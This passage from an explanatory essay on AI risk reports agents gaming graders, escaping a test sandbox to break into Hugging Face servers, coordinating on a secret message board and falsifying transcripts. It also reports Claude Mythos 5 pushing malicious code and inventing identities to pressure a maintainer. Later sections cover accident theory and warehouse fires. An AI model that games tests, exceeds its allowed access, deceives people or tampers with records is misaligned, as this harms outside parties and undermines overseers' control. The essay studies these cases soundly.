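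Training can also make a model more likely to side with whatever is grading it over its users or developers. After reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's attempts at a task, it is normally hard to tell whether the model is trying to do what its users want or to please its grader, because both usually call for the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which side it took. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

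A model that pursues a grader's approval has an incentive to knowingly break rules whenever doing so scores better. It would also have an incentive to rebel if it ever determined that taking over the grading was the surest way to get a good score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Google built tests to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging safety monitoring, and the model did not do so. In rare cases during training, however, it did try to game its grading. Højmark and colleagues' work would lead one to expect both findings.

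Google's report also describes an accident in one training run that makes other evidence harder to interpret. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Investigators of AI incidents rely heavily on the system's written reasoning, and a model trained this way may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

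### Contrived scenarios and models that notice the test

The blackmail scenario was contrived. Lynch and colleagues left the model few other ways to achieve its goal and put the compromising emails where it would find them. They also reported knowing of no case of such behaviour in real use. The test showed that models would resort to blackmail under pressure, which many people had doubted, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an AI office assistant is to blackmail somebody next year.

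The suspicion that models recognise a test is more troublesome because recognition can distort the results in either direction. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by what the model said and may have differed in other ways. If the belief did cause it, models that recognise a test look safer than they are.

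Models' awareness of being tested appears to be a growing problem for these experiments. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated attacks to test several recent models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* reports that they excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from one set of experiments because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in those experiments, but the researchers think this may partly reflect its suspicion that its alignment was being tested. The same doubt applies to Gemini 4 Argon's record of no sabotage.

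A model can also misbehave *because* it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to disregard such results. Some models say they are in a simulation even in ordinary use, so the belief does not protect the people they deal with. In the summer of 2026, agents from two developers did serious things to real companies and people, in scenarios that nobody had written to elicit that behavior.

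### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but many of them left their test environment, found one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

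OpenAI gave its explanation in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a separate account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three worked at OpenAI's premises for six days without payment and had around 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and wrote in their reasoning.

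OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one that was stuck on an impossible task set up an unsanctioned message board and asked for help. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Some 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

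The agents wanted a passing score. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked.

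OpenAI (2026) had at first described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were more interested in the scorer. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89. It judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail.

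The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's version never did, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and passed. They carried out the whole attack to get around a check that did not exist. Everything else they did followed from this ordinary error about the rules of the test, although the error does not excuse the break-in.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Training reinforced complex cheating, which OpenAI's monitors showed becoming more common during one run that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package used a flaw in the testing interface to obtain the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. It had briefly wondered in its reasoning whether this was allowed. OpenAI also thinks the secret communication grew out of legitimate training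 in which agents work together on tasks. Severe cases of agents sharing data without permission increased during the same run.

This fits what Højmark and colleagues had found in o3, which paid more attention to the grader as it went through more reinforcement learning. At Hugging Face, the agents were trying to satisfy a grader they had partly imagined. But the account of how training produced this behaviour comes from OpenAI itself. The independent investigation did not cover that question, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model.

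The test conditions also mattered, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, putting the model in the normal ChatGPT set-up with its usual instructions could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios reports that there were earlier warnings. A team saw an agent using a message board about a month before a security alert on 27 June, and the staff on call that day let the evaluation continue.

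### Had the agents gone rogue?

Headlines said the agents had gone "rogue". On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported two opinions of the word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it. "It's not gone rogue," he said; it had been asked to do something and had done it by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. He added that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

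The two disagree less than the headlines suggest, since neither claimed that the system had developed malicious goals of its own. They differ over whether it did as it was told, and the later evidence favours Hobbhahn. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was clearly told to use only one particular flaw and that it would fail if it used any other approach, so an agent that breaks into another company's servers after reading those instructions is not simply following orders.

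The transcripts show that many of the agents understood they were cheating, although Fortune (2026) had earlier suggested that they may not have seen their work that way. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts and found agents often writing that what they were doing was unintended. They found none that had decided the hack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

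A few agents did stop. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept investigating but did not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agents did not send the email, but they continued hacking. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

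By the definitions used for the warehouse, this is version (d), a knowing violation, because the agents could tell that the break-in was forbidden and did it to score well. The label fits some agents better than others. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Its violation was partly a mistake, because it wrongly believed that a fellow agent could give permission.

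Woodward's objection to the word "rogue" still has merit. The word can mean a system that breaks the rules to pass a test or one that wants to be rid of its operators, and headline readers would probably have pictured the second.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

AISI had its own incident the same month. To compare two simulated networks, it had agents try to break into them and retrieve a protected piece of data, running the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as it usually did for such tests, so this time no agent had to escape to get online. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, which exceeded the scope in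 nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. It also tried to get other AI coding tools to run harmful instructions. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

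*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the model had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty. But Mythos 5 had often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, and the belief explains the attack, this case looks more like the misread gate than the knowing restart.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the attack. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

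After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. It mostly stopped only when a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model may well have given the wrong answer about the maintainer if asked when it had only its original evidence. But correcting the answer did not prevent the attack, so the attack can't have depended on the false belief.

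The model's bad arguments also favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files because they use AI assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' answers for 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been careless, some of its bad arguments should have favoured the opposite conclusion. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning". One practical danger is that a monitor reading the model's thoughts may accept the excuse.

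Mythos 5 produced invalid arguments more often than the other models tested, but other models also attacked. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in only three models, all of them Anthropic's. In many attacks, the model did not consider harm at all. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

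This case is closest to a knowing violation, with some self-deception, but that label is harder to justify here than it was for Hugging Face. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told, so the model had to infer the prohibition. The replays indicate that it could infer this with a little more evidence, and would have attacked anyway. They also indicate that a blunt written order in the model's own summary stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. A system determined to defeat its operators would be unlikely to stop because of such a note.

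Here too, impossible tasks explain only some of the behavior. In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going out of bounds. In others, it went out of bounds even though it had all it needed to solve the exercise properly.

### Did any of the agents want to escape control?

The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a score, but that doesn't rule out a revolt. Some of them might have deliberately tried to weaken OpenAI's control to get that score.

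Of the 100 agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues classified, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring infrastructure or credentials. Many collected these without a clear idea of how they would help, hoping they would be useful to the group. This is a fair real-world example of the premise that resources serve many goals. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale by making a transcript misrepresent what had happened. Operators rely on such records to supervise agents, so falsifying them weakens control whatever the reason.

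In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about altering transcripts seem to have wanted to fool the automated scorer they expected. They showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, where a human investigator would look. Agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks at both companies, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. Reasoning about how to hide from people was rare and weak.

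The agents' attitude to their own survival is more telling, because the argument for revolt predicts that an agent will try to keep running. On the message board, agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after reasoning that its own chances were probably "near zero" already. The inequality in the revolt argument would predict this behavior for a system that expects to gain little by continuing, but the behavior is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive for its own sake. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

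The episode that looks most like an attack on the operators came later, between 13 and 19 July, when agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the agents were again trying to complete the evaluations. That may be right, but the independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's word. If any agents in this affair were trying to escape supervision, the evidence is most likely to come from that week.

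Replays like those AISI ran on Mythos 5 would help, but so far there have been none. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

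The evidence against revolt is firmer in the AISI case. The agents did not try to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's systems. Mythos 5 concealed a great deal, but from a software maintainer who was in its way. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. That would be alarming if the agent were trying to act against its operators, but here it was helping others with the exercise.

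Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding that its models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents and no others of similar severity. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that deceived its operators without going online. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents were different failures that people had grouped together. Their common feature, in his view, was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

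## The argument that a capable AI would fail through ordinary error

In version (b) of the warehouse accident, the system has an acceptable goal and no wish to hurt anyone. It restarts the belt because it has drawn the wrong conclusion from a swinging gate. An argument that AI will do serious harm in this way doesn't have to explain where a bad goal would come from, or why a system would act on it. It has four premises:

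1. Capable systems still make errors.
2. Capability earns them longer tasks, more authority and fewer checks, so each error can cost more.
3. Complex, tightly coupled operations turn small errors into large ones.
4. Some of the resulting accidents could be catastrophic.

Hardly anybody denies that capable systems make errors. Whether those errors could add up to a catastrophe is much more doubtful.

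### Capable systems still err

Suppose a system gets each step of a job right 99.9% of the time, and the job has 1,000 steps. The chance that it gets every step right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. At 99.99% per step, the chance rises to 90%. To have a 99% chance of completing the job without an error, the system can make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

Most errors endanger no one. In a warehouse, an error usually puts a parcel in the wrong bay. But a system that gets 99.9% of steps right makes one error per 1,000-step job on average. If one error in a thousand endangers somebody, a site that runs ten such jobs a day can expect a dangerous error about every 100 days.

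This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Neither is true of real agents.

Errors may cluster, which would make the system look more reliable on most days without changing the total number of errors. Suppose the warehouse system makes no errors on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth, when low sun dazzles the cameras, it gets one step in a hundred wrong. Its average accuracy per step is still 99.9%. About 90% of jobs are then free of errors instead of 37%, but a job on a bad day has ten errors on average.

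There is evidence that agents' failures cluster. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR data in which an agent's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result 83% of the time. Independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time, so retrying a failed task helps less than one might hope.

One error can also lead to another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their own earlier errors are still in the text they are working from. Telling a model to check its work did not fully fix this. Hiding the older text helped a good deal, but only because the task didn't require that text.

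The length of a job can affect accuracy on each step, even without earlier errors. Zhao ran four experiments in which two open models did the same task at two lengths. In all four, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the opening steps, which were identical in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seem to explain the largest part of the effect. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that multiplying per-step reliability measured on short jobs may overestimate reliability on long ones.

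How failures build up over a real task is still unsettled. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. He abandoned this in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate per minute falls as a task goes on. Zhao's mathematics shows that such data can't establish whether it does, because if some tasks are much harder than others, the overall record will show a falling rate even when the rate is constant within each task.

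The disagreement matters most for dangerous work, which requires high reliability. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours. If its failure rate stayed constant during a task, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take an expert about ten minutes. If the rate fell as the task went on, which Hamilton found to be typical of AI agents, those tasks would have to be under 40 seconds long. Ord calls estimates at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

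Correcting errors makes a long job much more likely to succeed. A system that is 99.9% reliable per step has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step job without an error. If the system or its operators catch and repair 90% of errors before they do harm, its effective reliability per step rises to 99.99%, and the chance of finishing with no uncorrected error rises to 90%. If they catch 99%, that chance rises to 99%. Aircraft can likewise fly safely when some parts fail, because other parts and people compensate.

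Agents seem to be poor at correcting errors, at least in runs that fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the original fault in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical fault occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The misread gate is the same kind of failure, since the badge record showed that the technician was still inside. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

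These figures can't be used to estimate how many errors agents catch, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would usually have succeeded and so been left out.

More capable systems should make fewer errors and catch more of them, which is why Shah and colleagues treat greater capability as a large part of the remedy for mistakes. Models have improved, but unevenly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that the reliability of reasoning models had improved more slowly than their accuracy. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's latest tests also found models weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows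 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Developers can train a model intensively on work that a program can mark, such as code, but it is harder to automatically mark a judgement about whether a gate swung shut behind a technician or in front of one.

The premise is true, but it is little help in estimating how much harm to expect, which depends on how many errors get through and what the system controls at the time.

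### Capability earns longer tasks and fewer checks

Companies give more work to systems that do it well. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of the task length at which the best model succeeds half the time rose from about five hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart. The plausible range for the newer model was wide, from 5 to 66 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A company may therefore have to decide how far to trust a system before anyone knows how reliable it is.

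Giving an AI system more authority does not necessarily increase total harm. Suppose a warehouse has 40 conveyor belts, each with its own controller, and each controller causes an accident once in 1,000 days. The site has an accident every 25 days on average. The company then replaces the controllers with one AI system that runs every belt and is ten times as reliable. It makes a dangerous error only once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, but each error causes an accident on all 40 belts at once. The average rate of belt accidents falls from one every 25 days to one every 250, but the accidents now happen 40 at a time.

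Most people would accept that tradeoff, and they might be right to. But nobody on the site will have dealt with such an accident before.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants. She observed that designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The most important of these is taking over when the automation fails.

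Automation erodes the skills controllers need when they have to take over. An experienced controller adjusts a plant with a few smooth actions. After years of only watching, the same person may overcorrect, set the plant swinging around its target, and be unable to tell whether the plant or their own handling is at fault. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Controllers need to know the plant's current state as well. Before automation, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but in an emergency they have to act without this preparation. They also need more skill than usual, because something is usually already wrong with the plant when they take over.

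Watching the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making people write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for staff to judge whether a computer's decisions are right when the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

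Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. In the example with 40 belts, the company would have to keep paying for drills through 27 uneventful years.

A second AI system could do the monitoring. Its attention wouldn't lapse after half an hour, and it could check decisions as fast as the first system makes them. This would improve on the control rooms of 1983, but a monitor built on the same model may misread the same gate. Somebody also has to notice when the monitor is wrong, which is the problem Bainbridge raised about the alarm. Human supervisors do more than watch. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human performance, which designers often treat as a defect, is an asset that most safety measures depend on. For example, a supervisor who departs from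 the procedure to look in the cage may save the technician.

A company may cut its checks as its systems improve, though nothing forces it to, because checks cost money and one that has found nothing for a year looks like waste. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no other way to get the work done.

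### Complex, tightly coupled operations enlarge small errors

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains why the same small error can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Perrow rated operations on two dimensions.

One dimension is how the parts interact. In a linear operation, they affect each other in an expected order that people can see, as on an assembly line. In a complex one, they also interact in ways that nobody planned and that staff can't easily observe. The other is coupling. A loosely coupled operation has slack, so people can stop, wait or use a substitute. In a tightly coupled one, each step quickly sets off the next, leaving little time to intervene.

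When an operation is both complex and tightly coupled, two or three minor faults can combine before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a "normal" accident because such systems will eventually produce one, however careful the staff are, even if such accidents are rare.

| Operation | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Mostly linear: parcels follow a visible route | Loose: a belt can stop while parcels wait |
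| Chemical plant | Complex: heat, pressure and by-products affect several processes at once | Tight: a reaction may not wait for a diagnosis |
| Power grid | Fairly linear on Perrow's chart, more complex now that markets and automatic controls also interact | Tight: supply has to match demand from second to second |

An AI system can make the warehouse riskier by changing how it works, even though the warehouse should be the safest place for one according to this chart. Badge readers, cameras and motors that once had little to do with each other now feed into one set of decisions, so a camera's view of a gate can override a badge record. If the company also uses the system to run the belts faster with fewer parcels waiting between them, it removes the slack that gave people time to react.

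Safeguards can add complexity as well. In one set of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which a content filter, meant to block harmful text, shut down the agent coordinating the others. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written, even though each component was doing roughly what its designers had intended.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes how this could happen on a larger scale. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, was answering Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents be the first to respond when an online service breaks down, and call a human only when stuck. Hochstein expects some companies to do this and expects it to work in many cases. But to fix anything, the agents will need permission to change the live system without asking.

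In Hochstein's scenario, the agents eventually meet a fault that is too complex for them. They attempt a repair without calling anyone, make the outage worse, and try again. By the time people get involved, they have to work out the original fault, the effects of several failed repairs, and what the agents are doing now. They may even have to work against the agents, which are still trying to fix the outage.

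This scenario is a prediction, and human engineers also make outages worse by trying to fix them. It is persuasive mainly because it needs no unusual failure. The agents add interactions that nobody planned, as Perrow would expect, and the people who take over have not been following events, as Bainbridge would expect. Hochstein also thinks better models may be harder to predict, because engineers know roughly how a colleague will behave in a crisis but not how an AI agent will.

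### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled operations for decades with very few disasters. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations to find out how. They called these high-reliability organisations.

According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), these organisations are all preoccupied with failure. Their staff report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, investigate near misses as seriously as accidents, and practise for surprises. If these habits keep the organisations safe, Perrow was too pessimistic, and an accident that looks inevitable on the chart is partly due to poor management.

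Perrow objected that an organisation could not handle both tight coupling and complex interactions. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses because there is no time for discussion, but complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, because no drill covers what is happening. The Berkeley researchers replied that the best organisations manage both, by following strict procedures in ordinary conditions and letting whoever knows most take over when conditions change.

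The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. An organisation with no disaster in thirty years may be well run or just lucky, and no accident-free period can disprove a theory that predicts an accident "sooner or later". Perrow's dimensions also have no agreed scale, and it is easy to find complexity in a plant after an accident. The chart is a reasonable guide to where an error could spread, but it can't be used to estimate how often accidents will happen.

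Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies try to copy high-reliability organisations, but they warn that the methods are "not a panacea". Engineers understand a nuclear reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model, and the reactor's components are more reliable. An aircraft carrier's crew also gets constant practice at its work, which automation takes away. AI companies don't always have the habits of high-reliability organisations either. Staff at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a high-reliability organisation would have treated that sighting as a near miss.

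### Could an accident be catastrophic?

An AI could cause a catastrophe through ordinary error, if a catastrophe means thousands of deaths. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, and an AI in charge of a similar plant could cause another such leak by misjudging a valve. It is much harder to say whether an accident could destroy civilisation or the human species.

Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is helpful because it does not treat a local failure as evidence of a permanent catastrophe. They consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and the loss of human influence over the future. They then ask what would have to happen for a local failure to lead to any of these. Their idea of an accident is broader than ordinary error, since it includes systems that successfully pursue a badly written objective.

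A power grid shows how one error can lead to a long chain of failures. Suppose an AI system misjudges the load and disconnects a line, and the failure spreads to neighbouring lines. Without electricity, communications fail, and then so do the deliveries of food and medicine that depend on them. Repair crews can't coordinate, so the power stays off longer, which makes communications harder to restore. The country still has engineers and spare parts, but nobody can get them to the right place. This would be a disaster, but at each stage something could stop it, such as a backup generator, another supplier, an emergency plan, or a region on a separate grid.

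Even if nothing did, the survivors would have to be permanently unable to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two parts of the risk with a simple identity. The chance of reaching a permanent outcome through a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after the catastrophe has happened. They give no numbers. For illustration, if the chance of a catastrophe were 1% and Q were 99%, this route would contribute a risk of 0.01%. An argument that stops at the blackout has addressed only the first factor.

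Extinction is especially hard to cause by accident because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. A system in revolt might search for survivors and adapt to their defences, which a blackout can't do. To cause extinction, an error alone would have to set off something that already had global reach.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest candidate for turning an ordinary AI error into a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun, agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. A third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it. An AI system that wrongly reported an attack could put commanders in the same position, and one that shortened the time for a decision could leave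 no time for anyone to talk them out of it. The resulting war could kill an enormous number of people, but showing that an AI error could start it doesn't establish whether it would kill everyone.

If thousands of sites run the same model, one flaw could also cause failures at all of them on the same day, without spreading from one to the next. Backups that relied on the same model would fail too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists correlated failures among agents as a concern but says empirical evidence is limited.

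An accident could also produce a rebellious system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers, while tidying code, accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model. They had meant to make it helpful and uplifting, but overnight it learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. A similar mistake in training a far more capable system might give it the kind of goal that the argument for revolt requires. The error would then endanger humanity through what the system set out to do.

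The remaining route is the passive loss of control that Uuk and colleagues describe, in which people gradually hand their decisions over to AI systems without any single disaster. A whole society would lose skills as Bainbridge's control-room workers do, and every later error would be harder to correct. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence becomes an existential loss only if people can never reverse it, and a control-room worker who has lost a skill can usually learn it again. For ordinary error to make the loss permanent, it would have to stop people from relearning, and nobody has yet explained how it would do that.

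## Accidents in warehouses, industry and other automated operations

Companies gave dangerous work to machines long before AI could do any of it, so much of the best evidence about how automation fails comes from systems with little or no AI. A conventional controller follows rules that engineers wrote and has no learned goals, so if it hurts somebody, the cause must be a fault in the machine or an error by its designers or the people around it. Such accidents can't settle whether a more capable system would rebel, but they show how errors get past safeguards. An AI system running the same equipment would depend on the same sensors, alarms and staff.

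### Two fires at Ocado

The British online grocer Ocado runs warehouses where robots drive across the top of a huge storage grid and pick groceries out of it. Its warehouse in Andover, Hampshire, had more than 500 robots. One of them caught fire in the early hours of a February morning in 2019. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives the sequence, drawing on security footage from inside the building:

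- At 1.41 am, an electrical arc set a robot alight while it was charging.
- The fire detection system, which samples the air, missed the fire. An engineer saw it at 2.15.
- Staff tried to put the fire out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2.26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time.
- Staff turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service, about an hour after the fire had started.

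Crews from seven fire services fought the fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse for four days but could not save the building. Some residents had to leave their homes. According to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*, Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs.

The fire started when a fault in a battery charging unit set light to a plastic lid on top of a robot. The robots steered themselves, but no AI error caused the fire. Automation had more to do with how hard it was to fight. The Andover warehouse had two dense blocks of storage, each about 120 metres by 80, without the forklift aisles that separate the racks in an ordinary warehouse. Ocado had not designed the blocks for people to enter, and the fire was deep inside one of them, where no crew could reach it.

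People made the most damaging mistakes by delaying the call and turning off the sprinklers. An AI system running the building could have made either mistake, but it might also have done better. The cameras recorded the robot catching fire 34 minutes before anybody noticed, so software monitoring the footage could have raised the alarm much earlier.

Ocado then removed the plastic lids, added smoke detectors close to the robots and planned to put heat sensors in the grid, according to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reveals robot battery charger caused Andover warehouse fire*. It also rebuilt the warehouse. The new building can handle up to 59,000 deliveries a week, compared with 30,000 orders a week at the old one, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire*.

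Ocado had another fire on 16 July 2021, started by a collision between three robots on the grid of its warehouse in Erith, south-east London. The Grocer reported that around 800 staff left the building, 100 firefighters attended, and Ocado cancelled or diverted thousands of orders. But this time the sprinklers worked and stayed on. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid. The site partly reopened two days later, and its robots were filling orders again the following week. Ocado credits the fire safety review it carried out in 2019. It has an interest in saying so, but the quick reopening supports its claim.

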